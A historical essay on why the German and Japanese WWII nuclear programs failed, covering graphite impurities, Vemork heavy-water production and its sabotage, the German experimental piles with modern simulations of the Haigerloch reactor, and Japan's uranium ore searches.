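Fermi did not publish the 1940 result. Szilard had been trying for a year to persuade physicists to keep fission research secret. Waltham recounts that Szilard cabled Joliot in April 1939 to ask him to delay publication "in view of possible misuse in Europe". Joliot published anyway, but Szilard eventually got his way at Columbia. The secrecy may have mattered, because a published value of 3.0 would have matched Heisenberg's prediction and given Bothe a good reason to suspect his graphite instead of carbon itself, although it would not have given Germany any purer graphite.

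The Americans nearly made Bothe's mistake. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe's experiment, Fermi burned some Speer graphite and found that the ash absorbed less than half as many neutrons as its boron content should have. Szilard guessed that the boron had evaporated. Herbert MacPherson, a physicist at National Carbon, replied that any such loss would be small, as Bothe also believed. The company also refused to research boron-free graphite because it thought the work would take too long.

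Szilard's side got its pure graphite largely through luck with the raw material. Manufacturers make the best graphite by heating petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining, in an electric furnace. In the winter of 1941–42 two physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania and learned that coke from the nearby Kendall refinery contained unusually little boron. They persuaded Speer to stop lining the furnace charge with dirtier coke, although this halved the yield. In May 1942 a test pile built with the new graphite reached a k of 0.995.

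The government then gave the graphite the highest priority in war production and took over National Carbon's capacity. The company raised its furnace temperature from 2,400 to about 3,000 °C, which boiled off most metal impurities but not the boron. It also had its workers' clothes washed in boron-free soap. Park and colleagues estimate that the cleaner coke accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement and the extra purification for one-third.

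### Why Germany did not pursue graphite

Heisenberg said in a 1967 interview that he and his colleagues had believed Bothe's values and so did not think carbon would work. Reed also holds that the error turned the German program toward heavy water. In Waltham's account, however, the physicists recognized that impurities were probably to blame and worked out further refining steps, but Army Ordnance, which paid for the research, ruled out trials because of their cost.

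The wartime reports only partly support either version. Bothe dismissed the possibility of boron contamination in January 1941. Three months later Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, measured about seven boron atoms per million in the Siemens graphite, enough to explain Bothe's result. Bothe apparently never learned of this directly, but the army did. Its review of the uranium work, dated 28 February 1942, acknowledged that the sample had contained a little boron but still rejected carbon, on the grounds that making it any purer was "practically impossible".

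Bothe's error probably delayed the program somewhat, but the army knew about the impurities when it made its decision. The passages quoted by Park and colleagues describe purer graphite as unobtainable rather than too expensive, though in wartime Germany the difference was small. Siemens had made its electrographite from American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940. It then had to use coke made from coal, which steelmakers were also short of.

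Park and colleagues conclude that the army made a rational choice. They show convincingly that the Siemens graphite was too impure, but Germany may have been able to make something better. American manufacturers also insisted in 1941 that they could not control boron, but less than two years later they had made hundreds of tons of suitable graphite because the government ordered them to. Germany never tried anything similar. It might not have needed graphite as pure as AGOT. Reed reports that Fermi's group also got k above 1 with material from U.S. Graphite, although those piles contained some uranium metal.

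Still, Germany had no known source of coke like Kendall's. In March 1942 Hanle found a sugar with almost no boron, but making graphite from sugar by the ton was uneconomical. A graphite pile would also have needed more uranium, and by then Germany had controlled Vemork for nearly two years, so heavy water looked like the easier choice.

### How Vemork made heavy water

Vemork concentrated heavy water by electrolysis, which drives off ordinary hydrogen about six times as readily as deuterium. The method is simple but uses a lot of electricity. By Waltham's figures, a plant must split 2,700 liters of water to get one liter containing 10 percent heavy water. At about 6 kilowatt-hours per liter split, that takes roughly 16 megawatt-hours, so a kilogram of pure heavy water would need at least 160 megawatt-hours. Waltham gives 320 megawatt-hours for the liter containing 10 percent heavy water,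 which seems about twenty times too high.

Norsk Hydro was already using this electricity to make fertilizer, at first by fixing nitrogen from the air in an electric arc. In the late 1920s it switched to the Haber process, which requires hydrogen. German factories got their hydrogen from coal and coke. Norway had little coal but the cheapest hydroelectric power in Europe, so Norsk Hydro used electricity to get hydrogen from water. The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes explains in the volume by Njølstad and colleagues that high mountain lakes kept the water supply steady all year and that few people lived on the land the company needed to flood. By 1929 Norsk Hydro's plant at Vemork was the largest in the world for splitting water.

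Jomar Brun, who ran the company's hydrogen research, and Leif Tronstad, a chemist in Trondheim, realized that this plant was concentrating heavy water as a by-product. In 1934 they added equipment to concentrate it further. Water passed through a series of electrolytic cells, starting on the top floor of a seven-story building and ending in nine high-concentration cells in the cellar. In the later stages the gas contained valuable deuterium, so combustion chambers burned it back into water for another pass. Norsk Hydro sold its first liter, which was 0.43 percent heavy water, in August 1934, and five months later it was producing heavy water more than 99 percent pure.

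### Output under German control

After the invasion of Norway, the occupation authorities put IG Farben in control of Norsk Hydro and ordered more heavy water. They first doubled the number of high-concentration cells to 18. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Operation Gunnerside* (2017) puts production at about 4 kg a day by the end of 1941, or 120 kg a month. The company, now called Hydro, gives 100 kg a month for the start of 1942. Before the occupation, the plant had made about 10 kg a month.

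Published accounts do not give consistent annual totals, but these rates allow a rough estimate. The table is based on the assumption that output rose gradually during 1941 and then stayed at 100 kg a month whenever the plant was running.

| Year | Monthly output, kg | Estimated total, kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1940, from May | 10 to 20 | 100 |
| 1941 | rising from 20 to 120 | 800 |
| 1942 | 100 | 1,200 |
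| 1943, to mid-November | 100, with a five-month stoppage | 550 |

The total is about 2,650 kg. Brun later calculated that Germany had received 2.5 tons from Vemork, so the estimate is probably close.

The Germans wanted much more heavy water. Hydrogen from the early cells still carried a lot of deuterium into the fertilizer works. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, and his colleague Hans Suess planned to recover the deuterium with the catalytic exchange method later used at Trail and return it to the cells. They expected this to raise production to about one reactor load a year, or 4 to 5 tons. In 1941 the Germans made Norsk Hydro install the equipment at its own expense.

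It is unclear how much the exchange equipment contributed. Hydro attributes the output of early 1942 to new installations that used a German method, but Waltham says the exchange plant was still under construction at the end of that year. Both may be right if some of the equipment started earlier than the rest. Output seems never to have exceeded 120 kg a month, about a third of what Harteck and Suess expected.

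Norsk Hydro received no payment for this heavy water. When its managers objected to German demands for a further increase, the Germans arrested the managing director, Bjarne Eriksen, and sent him to a concentration camp in early 1943.

### The glider raid

Tronstad passed information about Vemork to the British until he had to flee Norway in the autumn of 1941. In London he helped plan the attacks. British intelligence knew very little about German nuclear research, but it knew that Germany wanted more heavy water. In April or May 1942, mainly on that evidence, the British decided to stop production.

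Tronstad argued against bombing the plant because a hit on the ammonia tanks could kill many people in the nearby town of Rjukan, and bombs might not reach the heavy-water cells under several floors of concrete. The British instead planned to land soldiers by glider. On 18 October 1942 four Norwegians parachuted onto the Hardanger plateau to prepare a landing site. Helberg (1947), one of the four, recalled in *The Vemork Action* that they came down about 100 km from the marshes where the gliders were to land. They could carry only half of their equipment at a time and had to keep going back for the rest, and the journey took more than two weeks.

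On the night of 19 November two Halifax bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider. The gliders carried 34 British soldiers, who were to blow up the heavy-water plant and, if possible, the power station. The men on the ground heard an aircraft, but clouds hid their lights. One bomber and both gliders crashed in bad weather. All 41 men aboard died in the crashes or were executed afterward by the Germans.

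The raid had no effect on production and made the next one harder. The Germans found a map in the wreckage that marked Vemork as the target. They searched every house in Rjukan, laid mines around the factory, installed floodlights and doubled the sentries. The four Norwegians hid on the plateau all winter. When their food ran short, they lived on oats and moss until their leader shot a reindeer on Christmas Eve.

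### The Gunnerside sabotage

The second attempt, Operation Gunnerside, relied on fewer men and much better local information. Six more Norwegians, led by Joachim Rønneberg, parachuted onto the plateau in mid-February 1943. They too landed in the wrong place, and they waited out a storm for several days before they found the first party. Nine men took part in the attack.

The Germans guarded the suspension bridge to the factory but not the gorge beneath it, which both they and local contacts thought nobody could cross. Helberg went down in daylight to check and found a way across the river and up the other side. Rønneberg preferred this route because shooting the bridge guards would probably have led to the execution of local people. The men wore British uniforms to reduce the same risk.

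On the night of 27 February they crossed the river, followed a railway track to the fence and cut their way in shortly after midnight. Five men covered the guardhouse. Rønneberg and Fredrik Kayser crawled through a cable tunnel into the cellar and placed explosives along the 18 high-concentration cells, with help from a third man who had broken in through a window. A Norwegian night-shift worker asked them to wait while he looked for his glasses, which were hard to replace during the war. Rønneberg found them in the worker's logbook. He then lit 30-second fuses instead of the planned two-minute ones, so the team would be close enough to hear the explosion.

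The explosion was so muffled that a German guard came out, shone a flashlight around and went back inside. Nobody on either side was hurt, and all nine saboteurs escaped. Five of them skied to Sweden in 18 days.

The explosion destroyed all the cells and about 500 kg of heavy water. Estimates of the disruption range from six weeks to six months, partly because some measure how long the plant was out of action and others how long deliveries stopped. According to Grimnes, the high-concentration plant was out of action for one and a half to two months, but Vemork delivered no heavy water for five. The extra months were probably spent refilling the cells with enriched water. If so, adding five months of lost output to the 500 kg would count part of the loss twice. A better estimate is 500 kg plus two months of production, or about 700 kg.

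### The bombing of 16 November 1943

When the Americans learned that Vemork was running again, General Groves demanded a heavy air attack. Grimnes counts 173 bombers over the valley on 16 November 1943, while the museum and the company give 140. The bombs killed 21 or 22 Norwegian civilians.

They wrecked the power station and the water pipelines and severely damaged the factory, but left the heavy-water cells in the cellar almost undamaged. Both of Tronstad's objections had been correct. The owners demolished the factory in 1977. Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage* (2018) reports that archaeologists who dug through the rubble in 2017 found the heavy-water room intact.

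The Germans nevertheless stopped making heavy water at Vemork. They could have repaired the power supply, but they expected more raids, and Waltham says they were mainly worried about the production of explosives there. Ammonia from Vemork went into explosives as well as fertilizer and was more immediately useful to the German war effort than heavy water. The Germans decided to send the equipment and the partly enriched water to Germany.

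### The ferry

The shipment had to go down the valley by train, cross Lake Tinn on a ferry called the *Hydro*, and continue by rail. The saboteurs thought the lake was the only place where the Germans could never recover the cargo. They also knew that sinking the ferry would kill their neighbors. They asked London whether the result would be worth the likely reprisals, and London told them to go ahead.

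Knut Haukelid, who had been on the Gunnerside raid, boarded the ferry *Hydro* with two other men on the night before the crossing. German soldiers were guarding the railway wagons, but only a Norwegian watchman was watching the ferry, and he believed the men's cover story. The three men set a time bomb in the bilge. On Sunday 20 February 1944 it sank the ferry in deep water, and fourteen Norwegians and four Germans died. More people would have been on board on a weekday.

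Officials in London soon wondered whether the Germans had put dummy barrels on the ferry, because the operation had seemed too easy. Some barrels had floated, and after the war there were reports that heavy water from the shipment had reached Berlin. The NOVA television documentary *Hitler's Sunken Secret* (2005) followed a team that searched for the cargo with a remotely operated vehicle. The wreck lies 1,300 feet down, according to *Hitlers Sunken Secret*, a summary by the diving organization ProMare. The team found nine barrels and raised one with the number 26 still legible on its end.

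The barrel was first tested for leaks. Norsk Hydro added potash lye to the water in its cells to make it conduct electricity, so the contents should have been strongly alkaline. Their pH was 14, compared with about 9 for the lake, which showed that the seal had held for 60 years. Physicists at Imperial College London then compared the water's infrared spectrum with those of samples of known strength. They found that it contained 1.1 ± 0.2 percent heavy water, consistent with the 1 percent recorded on the shipping list in Norsk Hydro's archives.

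A match with one barrel doesn't verify the whole list, but it makes a German deception unlikely. According to the list, the shipment contained the equivalent of about half a ton of pure heavy water, most of it in very dilute form. The shipment totaled about 15 tons of liquid, so the average concentration was a little over 3 percent. The low-numbered barrels held the most concentrated material and were little more than half full, which explains why some barrels floated. The Germans probably recovered those floating barrels, so the attack destroyed less than half a ton of pure heavy water.

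Even dilute heavy water was worth shipping. By the time electrolysis has raised the concentration to 1 percent, it has already split more than 99 percent of the original water, so a fairly small plant in Germany could have finished the work. But the cargo's half ton was only a tenth of what a reactor needed, too little for the sinking to have effectively ended German work on nuclear weapons. The Times of Israel's *Program examines drowned boat that halted Nazi nuke program* repeats the common claim that it did, and also reports a later sonar survey that found at least 18 barrels.

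Brun calculated that Germany would have received about 5 tons of heavy water without the attacks, twice what it got, which puts the loss at about 2.5 tons. Adding up the losses from each attack gives a somewhat higher figure of 2.9 tons. Germany lost about 700 kg to the Gunnerside raid and up to 500 kg in the sinking of the ferry. Closing the plant after the bombing deprived it of another 100 kg a month, or about 1.7 tons by April 1945. The total would be higher still if the exchange plant had reached its planned output.

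### Plans for a plant in Germany

German chemists considered making heavy water in Germany before the country controlled Vemork. Early in 1940 Harteck and Karl-Friedrich Bonhoeffer, a physical chemist in Leipzig who had advised Norsk Hydro on its original plant, discussed how to do it. Bonhoeffer favored electrolysis, and Harteck thought catalytic exchange would be cheaper. They approached IG Farben, but then the invasion of Norway gave Germany a working plant.

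At the end of 1941 Harteck tried again, this time with Klaus Clusius, a physical chemist in Munich. They proposed a German plant and considered three methods: the two used at Vemork and repeated distillation of liquid hydrogen. Army Ordnance preferred to expand Vemork because it was the cheapest option.

The army was right about cost, at least for electrolysis. Germany made its hydrogen from coal, so it had no large electrolytic plant that produced enriched water as a by-product. Making 5 tons of heavy water by electrolysis alone would have taken about 800,000 megawatt-hours, a full year's output from a 90-megawatt power station. But the army's choice left the program with a single source, in an occupied country where the engineers were reporting to London. The three American distillation plants took less than a year to build, so a German plant approved at the end of 1941 might have been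 running before the Americans bombed Vemork, if the army could have found the steel and labor.

After the bombing, Germany had to produce heavy water at home. The work dragged on for more than a year, which Waltham blames on bitter disputes with IG Farben over price and patents. The company was in a strong position because the researchers were relying on it to build and run the plant, and the army had passed up the chance to settle the terms while Vemork was still producing.

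Each experiment that exposed the existing stock to air also diluted it slightly, because heavy water absorbs ordinary moisture. The researchers tried to build a small plant to repurify it, using equipment from Norway, but air raids on Hamburg and Berlin were forcing the laboratories to move to the countryside.

In 1943 Karl-Hermann Geib, a chemist at the Leuna works in central Germany, worked out a better method of producing heavy water than those in use, which exchanges deuterium between water and hydrogen sulfide gas at two temperatures. In a cold tower, deuterium moves from the gas into the water. In a hot tower, some of it moves back into the gas, which returns to the cold tower to enrich more water. The process needs no catalyst, and because the gas circulates in a closed loop, it needs no electrolysis to make fresh hydrogen. Germany never built a plant to use it. Jerome Spevack independently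 developed the same process at Columbia University, and the large North American plants used it after the war.

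## Did the shortage of heavy water stop the German reactor?

Germany received about 2.5 tons of heavy water from Vemork. Heisenberg and Döpel thought in 1942 that a reactor would need twice as much, but modern simulations of the last German pile give a lower requirement of about 3.7 tons. Without the Allied attacks, Germany could have had that much by the summer of 1944, so the attacks may well have kept it from building a small experimental reactor. German officials had given up on a bomb before the first raiding party left Scotland, so the attacks did not prevent one.

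### The piles from Leipzig to Berlin

L-IV, which Heisenberg and Döpel assembled in Leipzig in May 1942, was the first German pile to show a clear gain in neutrons. They put layers of uranium powder and heavy water inside an aluminum sphere about 80 cm across, sank it in a tank of water and placed a neutron source at the center. According to Waltham, 13 percent more neutrons reached the surface than the source gave off. The two men based their estimate of 5 tons of heavy water and 10 tons of metal on this result. An explosion that June destroyed the pile along with its heavy water.

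Diebner's group at Gottow made the next advance, using uranium cubes. In April 1943 the group froze 108 cubes into a block of heavy-water ice (G-II). Rearranging cubes in ice was slow, so later that year Diebner hung 240 cubes on fine wires in liquid heavy water (G-III). Reed calls G-III the best result up to then but gives its gain as only 6 percent, less than half of Leipzig's. The figure may be a mistake for 106 percent, which would mean slightly more than twice as many neutrons as the source supplied.

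Heisenberg's group in Berlin kept arranging its uranium in layers. For B-VI, in the spring of 1944, it tested one-centimeter uranium plates at several spacings and found that 18 cm worked best. For B-VII it surrounded the tank with 10 tons of graphite, which reflected escaping neutrons back into the pile. Karl Wirtz later claimed that the group never meant B-VII to become critical.

| Pile | Date | Uranium metal | Heavy water | Result |
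|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig L-IV | May to June 1942 | over 0.75 tons, powder | 0.14 tons | first clear gain |
| Gottow G-II | April 1943 | 0.23 tons, cubes | 0.2 tons, frozen | better than any earlier pile |
| Gottow G-III | Late 1943 | 0.56 tons, cubes | 0.59 tons | better than G-II |
| Berlin B-VI | Spring 1944 | 0.9 to 2.1 tons, plates | 1.5 tons | best with plates 18 cm apart |
| Berlin B-VII | Late 1944 | 1.25 tons, plates | 1.5 tons | better than any earlier pile |
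| Haigerloch B-VIII | Spring 1945 | 1.5 tons, cubes | 1.5 tons | 6.7-fold multiplication |

### Heisenberg's group and Diebner's group

The two groups competed for the same materials. When the army took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin, its Dutch director left for America, and in 1940 the army appointed Diebner to run it. The staff had wanted Heisenberg. Wirtz and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father was the second-highest official in the Foreign Ministry, lobbied for him until he got the post in 1942. Diebner then moved to Gottow, where he continued his own experiments.

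The physicist Walther Gerlach, who took charge of German nuclear physics in January 1944, had insisted on absolute authority over its funds, but he let Heisenberg's and Diebner's groups work separately until almost the end of the war. As a result, Heisenberg's group spent 1944 testing uranium plates with 1.5 tons of heavy water, although Diebner had already got better results using uranium cubes and much less heavy water.

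On 30 January 1945 Gerlach ordered the Berlin group to evacuate. The group took its uranium and heavy water to Stadtilm, where Diebner was now working, so most of the country's stock was briefly in one place. Heisenberg persuaded Gerlach to let him move on to Haigerloch, a village in the southwest with a cellar cut into a cliff. According to Park, Zhao and colleagues in *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, his team travelled by foot, bicycle and cart with most of the uranium and about half of the heavy water. The move took most of a month.

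### How close the Haigerloch pile came

For B-VIII, Heisenberg's group finally adopted cubes. It hung 664 of them on 78 wires in a magnesium-alloy tank surrounded by graphite and then ordinary water. The physicists gradually pumped in the heavy water while watching the neutron count. With the tank full, the neutrons had multiplied 6.7 times, but the reaction still died away without the neutron source.

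A multiplication of 6.7 appears to give k directly. If each neutron leads to k new ones, each of those leads to k more, and so on, one starting neutron produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This total equals 6.7 when k is 0.85. Grasso, Oppici and colleagues (2009), a group of Italian nuclear engineers, simulated B-VIII on a computer and got a similar k, 0.86. They blamed the layout, because a neutron has to travel about 11 cm through heavy water to slow down and the gaps between the cubes were only 5 to 8 cm. They also found that impurities in the surrounding graphite made almost no difference. Reed accepted their explanation, but *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg's B-VIII Reactor* (2022) criticizes the Italian study's use as the standard source for historians.

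Later simulations contradict the Italian group's result. To save computing effort, the group had replaced each chain of cubes with a solid cylinder in which uranium, aluminum and heavy water were evenly mixed. That removes the main advantage of using lumps. Uranium-238 captures neutrons most readily at certain intermediate speeds, and in a lump the outer layer absorbs most of these neutrons and shields the metal inside. Without this shielding, uranium spread evenly through the water captures more neutrons, which lowers the multiplication factor k. Park and colleagues report that a separate model gave a k of 0.85 with the cylinders and 0.945 with real cubes.

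Their own model of the pile gave 0.938. Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala and colleagues (2025) got 0.952 using different software in *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*. B-VIII was therefore considerably closer to critical than the usual figure implies.

These results leave the measured 6.7 unexplained. Park and colleagues think later readers misunderstood it. They think Heisenberg compared the number of neutrons just outside the graphite with the number outside the outermost water, a ratio that cannot go into the formula above. Wiesenmüller and colleagues treat 6.7 as an ordinary multiplication and suspect dirty heavy water or a faulty measurement. Park and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because Heisenberg and Wirtz also reported a k of 1.11 for an infinitely large pile with the same arrangement, and Park and colleagues' model gives 1.116.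 The arrangement of cubes and water worked, but the real pile was too small, and about 16 percent of its neutrons leaked out or disappeared into the graphite, which lowers k from 1.116 to 0.938.

### What would have made it critical

Wider spacing would not have helped in the same tank. Wiesenmüller and colleagues varied the center-to-center spacing of the five-centimeter cubes and found that k was 0.868 at 10 cm, 0.952 at the actual 14 cm, and 0.650 at 20 cm. Park and colleagues agree with the Italian group that neutrons need more than one gap's width of heavy water to slow down fully, and put the distance at 18 to 20 cm. But a neutron can pass several cubes while slowing down, and more water between them also absorbs more neutrons. The smallest critical pile in their study has 2.3 liters of heavy water per cube, only slightly more than the 2.1 liters at Haigerloch.

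Extra uranium alone would not have helped much either. Six-centimeter cubes, which Heisenberg would have preferred, contain 73 percent more metal than five-centimeter ones, but in the simulation they raised k only from 0.952 to 0.954. Seven-centimeter cubes lowered it. These results contradict Heisenberg's 1947 claim in *Nature* that a relatively small amount of additional uranium would probably have been enough.

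In a review published the following year, Heisenberg estimated that the pile needed to be nearly 50% larger. He treated it as a sphere with a radius of 71 cm and thought it would become critical at 80 cm. *Heisenberg's reactor equation and his last reactor project B8* (2025) points out that he was relying on a result he had derived for spheres in 1939, although the core was a cylinder. The simulations, in which Wiesenmüller and colleagues enlarged the pile by adding rings of cubes at the same spacing, show that his estimate was too optimistic. The table gives their results, along with the amounts of heavy water, calculated here from the size of their tanks.

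| Rings of cubes | Cubes | Uranium, tons | Heavy water, tons | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as built | 664 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.952 |
| 5 | 936 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.979 |
| 6 | 1,344 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.998 |
| 7 | 1,820 | 4.3 | at least 4.2 | 1.011 |

Park and colleagues estimated that a self-sustaining chain reaction required at least 1,500 cubes, or about 3.5 tons of uranium metal, and 3,390 liters of heavy water, which weigh about 3.7 tons. Wiesenmüller and colleagues found that the available uranium would have been enough in a tank 35 percent wider, but that filling it would have taken about 3.7 tons of heavy water, almost two and a half times what the Germans had at Haigerloch. The heavy water estimates are nearly the same, although the uranium estimates differ, partly because Wiesenmüller and colleagues assumed perfectly pure graphite.

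Pooling the two groups' stocks would have brought the pile very near to critical. Together the groups had about 1,060 cubes, plus Heisenberg's plates. Subtracting the Leipzig loss from Vemork's deliveries leaves about 2.4 tons of heavy water. If Haigerloch got about half of the stock, as claimed, the total was roughly 3 tons. Either amount is close to the amount of heavy water in the table's five-ring pile, which has a k of 0.979.

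Purer heavy water might have supplied the remaining 2 percent. Wiesenmüller and colleagues assumed that the Germans' heavy water contained 5 percent ordinary water, and calculated that removing all of it would raise k for the original pile by 0.023. A similar gain in the five-ring pile would bring its k almost exactly to 1, or slightly below 1 in the more pessimistic model of Park and colleagues. A thicker layer of graphite would have helped too, and Germany had plenty of graphite. So a single, well-run group might have just managed to build a critical pile with the materials Germany had, but only if it had perfected the design and repurified its heavy water in time.

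A German pile that went critical could have been dangerous. Heisenberg believed that a pile would steady itself at about 800 °C, because hot uranium-238 would capture more neutrons. B-VIII's only emergency control was a block of cadmium to throw into the tank. Reed considers Heisenberg's reasoning mistaken. Wiesenmüller and colleagues do expect heating to lower k, but calculate that the seven-ring pile, once full, could have run out of control within a fraction of a second. Filling the tank slowly would have given the physicists some warning.

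### If the Allies had not attacked

According to popular accounts, Diebner believed that losing the Norwegian heavy water was the main reason Germany had no working reactor by 1945. The dates largely support this explanation.

Based on Vemork's estimated output, Germany had received about 2.1 tons of heavy water by the end of 1942. Another 100 kg a month without interruption would have brought the total to 3.7 tons in the spring of 1944, or by early summer if the heavy water lost in the Leipzig explosion also had to be replaced. The new reactor bunker in Berlin was ready in spring 1944, and Degussa's plates and cubes would have come to about 4.6 tons of uranium metal.

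The bombing of November 1943 mattered more to this outcome than the sabotage nine months earlier. Without the bombing, Germany would have had enough heavy water around the end of 1944, despite the sabotage. Without the sabotage, the bombing would still have stopped deliveries at about 3.2 tons, too little for a critical pile unless the physicists improved the design or the purity of the heavy water.

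Enough heavy water would still not have guaranteed a reactor. One group would have needed all of it, and Heisenberg would have had to give up his uranium plates or find a way to make them work as well as cubes. Air raids on Berlin were also disrupting the work, and one in February 1944 hit the neighboring chemistry institute. The physicists believed they needed 5 tons of heavy water, which Vemork could not have delivered before about June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered.

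Ole Kristian Grimnes, in the volume by Njølstad and colleagues, is more cautious than Diebner and considers the shortage a plausible cause of the reactor's failure, alongside the bombing of Germany and the low priority of nuclear research. But these causes were connected, since a program with higher priority might have had a second source of heavy water before the bombing.

### The decisions of 1942

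Historians such as Mark Walker attribute the German failure mainly to the army's withdrawal in early 1942 and the small scale of the work that remained. The order of events strongly supports their explanation for the failure to build a bomb.

On 5 December 1941, with German forces bogged down outside Moscow, the army's research chief, Erich Schumann, wrote to the institutes working on uranium that their work could continue only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". Eleven days later, a conference decided that the army would withdraw. The first attempt to attack Vemork came eleven months after that conference, and the first successful attack came three months later. The army did not end its involvement completely until March 1943, shortly after the sabotage, but it had made the important decision in December 1941.

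Speer, the armaments minister, again asked the physicists about deadlines in the autumn of 1942, a few months after Heisenberg had told him that Germany could not produce a bomb. According to Speer's memoirs, which Grimnes quotes, they told him not to count on anything for three or four years, and he dropped the idea of a bomb because he expected the war to be over by then. The remaining aim was a reactor that could power submarines.

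American scientists had made much the same forecast. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that bombs could be available in three or four years, at a cost of $80 million to $130 million. Roosevelt approved the committee's recommendations, and the following March he urged that the project move ahead quickly. Germany's leaders, given a similar timetable, decided against such a push because they expected the war to end sooner and had less industry to spare.

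The German physicists later gave a more flattering explanation, that they had held back to avoid giving Hitler a bomb. Reed calls this a self-serving rationalization. He traces it to the summer of 1945, when ten of them were prisoners at Farm Hall, an English country house, and reacted to the news of Hiroshima first with disbelief and then with claims of moral restraint. Their reactor work shows little reluctance. Heisenberg's group was still moving uranium across Germany in the last weeks of the war to build another reactor.

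Even a working heavy-water reactor would have left Germany far from a bomb. CP-3, the American heavy-water reactor, ran at about 300 kilowatts. At that power, a reactor would take more than fifty years to make the six kilograms of plutonium in one bomb. Germany would also have needed a chemical plant to separate the plutonium, and Reed notes that its physicists had apparently done little research on the process. Grimnes saw a more immediate danger that Germany might use a reactor to make radioactive material and spread it as a poison.

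The Allies could not know in 1943 how far the German program had fallen behind. Grimnes argues that the attacks were worthwhile given the information available at the time, and Njølstad, in the introduction to the volume, credits them with helping to end British and American fears of a German bomb.

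## Japan's search for uranium ore

Japan probably never had enough uranium for one bomb, while Germany ended the war with most of its uranium still in storage. The Japanese army and navy looked for ore at home and in Korea, China, Burma and Mongolia, and asked Germany for what they could not find. The shortage would have stopped a large program, but Japan never reached that scale. Its only enrichment device failed while working with tiny amounts of uranium.

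In October 1940 Tatsusaburo Suzuki reported to Lieutenant General Takeo Yasuda that an atomic bomb was possible but that uranium would be hard to get. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016) dates the army's project, Ni-Go, to April 1941, when the army authorized the physicist Yoshio Nishina to study a bomb at RIKEN, a research institute in Tokyo. A navy committee of physicists concluded in March 1943 that not even the United States could build a bomb during the war. Another branch of the navy still paid for F-Go, a project led by Bunsaku Arakatsu at Kyoto Imperial University to enrich uranium by centrifuge.

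### What Japan had at the start

Japan's armies could not reach any of the world's four concentrated uranium deposits. Two were in North America, one was in the Congo, which sided with the Allies from 1940, and one was at Joachimsthal, which Germany held.

In Japan, geologists knew of uranium mainly in pegmatites, coarse-grained bodies that form from the last part of a granite melt to solidify. Pegmatites usually contain uranium in scattered crystals of rare minerals, so miners have to break a lot of quartz and feldspar to get a little uranium. A Geological Survey of Japan article from the early 1960s, *最近における日本のウラン鉱床*, lists only pegmatites and some young sand deposits as known sources before 1954. A systematic search then found more than a hundred new deposits in under ten years. North Korea later mined uranium around Hungnam, a former center of Japanese industry. A lack of prospecting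 therefore caused part of the wartime shortage, although many of the later finds may have been too poor to help.

Before the war, Japan had little reason to look for uranium ore. Its main interest was radium, which was used in luminous paint for aircraft and ship instruments. Eiichiro Tokumoto of the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (2025) reports that the largest paint maker bought radium from the Canadian company Eldorado at the navy's request. Eldorado had already separated the radium from the ore, so the uranium stayed in Canada.

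### Kikune and Ishikawa

The army hoped to get uranium from the Kikune mine in Korea. According to an account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, General Toranosuke Kawashima, the army's procurement director, "wanted to cry" when he saw how little the mine produced. In 1944 the army's air technical department ordered 500 kg of uranium oxide from Kikune, then requested another 500 kg before regular mining had begun. The navy asked the munitions ministry for 500 kg that summer, and Nishina also wanted some. The account doesn't give the mine's ore grade or total yield.

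The three 500 kg orders would have contained about 1,270 kg of uranium, or 15 percent of the 8,300 kg used to produce one Hiroshima-type bomb. They were larger relative to what the army thought a bomb required. In an exchange quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Major General Nobuuji, the army's liaison with Nishina, took the requirement to be 10 kg of uranium and asked why 10 kg of ordinary explosive would not do. If he meant uranium-235, one bomb would have needed at least 1,600 kg of natural uranium oxide, close to the 1,500 kg ordered. This may be a coincidence, since the army and navy ordered separately.

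In April 1945 RIKEN began mining for the army at Ishikawa, in Fukushima Prefecture. About 150 schoolboys dug there, according to Kanda's *History lesson*, a report for the Asahi newspaper. One of them, Hidetada Yoshida, described the work in The Japan Times' *95 year old speaks of wartime uranium mining fukushima* (2025). The boys worked in pairs with pickaxes and rope baskets. They could not recognize the ore, so they kept showing rocks to the officials in charge.

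The work was slow because Ishikawa had no continuous seam of uranium ore to follow. *福島県石川町ウラン鉱試錐調査報告*, a report on test drilling there in 1955, describes three main pegmatite bodies and a few small outcrops, shaped like irregular lenses, pipes or lumps. Miners had once worked some of them for feldspar and quartz.

Neither Yoshida nor Kiwamu Ariga, a fellow digger whom Kanda interviewed, said how much uranium the mine yielded, and a schoolboy was unlikely to know. Their memories also differ. Ariga remembered hearing about a bomb the size of a matchbox, while Yoshida remembered one that a box of matches could set off. A school club that sent questionnaires to 21 of the former workers got contradictory answers.

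### China, Burma and Mongolia

Missions to Burma and Mongolia found no useful ore. *The Kuroda Papers* (Rider, Hehl and Injerd, 2017) also describes a uranium mining project that RIKEN managed in Manchuria. Its evidence is an American intelligence report sent from Shanghai in March 1946, and it gives no yield for the project.

Evidence for purchases in China is just as weak. In the Los Angeles Times' *New Details Emerge About Japan's Wartime A-Bomb Program*, Robert Wilcox, who wrote a book arguing that Japan had a serious bomb program, put the purchases at $25 million. At the 1941 American price of $4.52 a kilogram, that sum would have bought about 5,500 tons of black oxide, more than the Manhattan Project had obtained by the end of July 1945. The figure cannot be used to estimate the quantity, and it could reflect a payment in depreciated wartime currency converted at an official exchange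 rate.

The navy's buyer in Shanghai was Yoshio Kodama, an ultranationalist who ran a procurement agency there that Tokumoto describes as essentially looting Chinese property. Any uranium oxide Kodama found probably came from small commercial stocks, such as those kept for pottery glazes. Five days after the surrender, the navy agreed to repay a debt to him in radium. But the paint maker believed that some of the radium had come from Canada, so it is not evidence of an Asian source of uranium.

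### The requests to Germany

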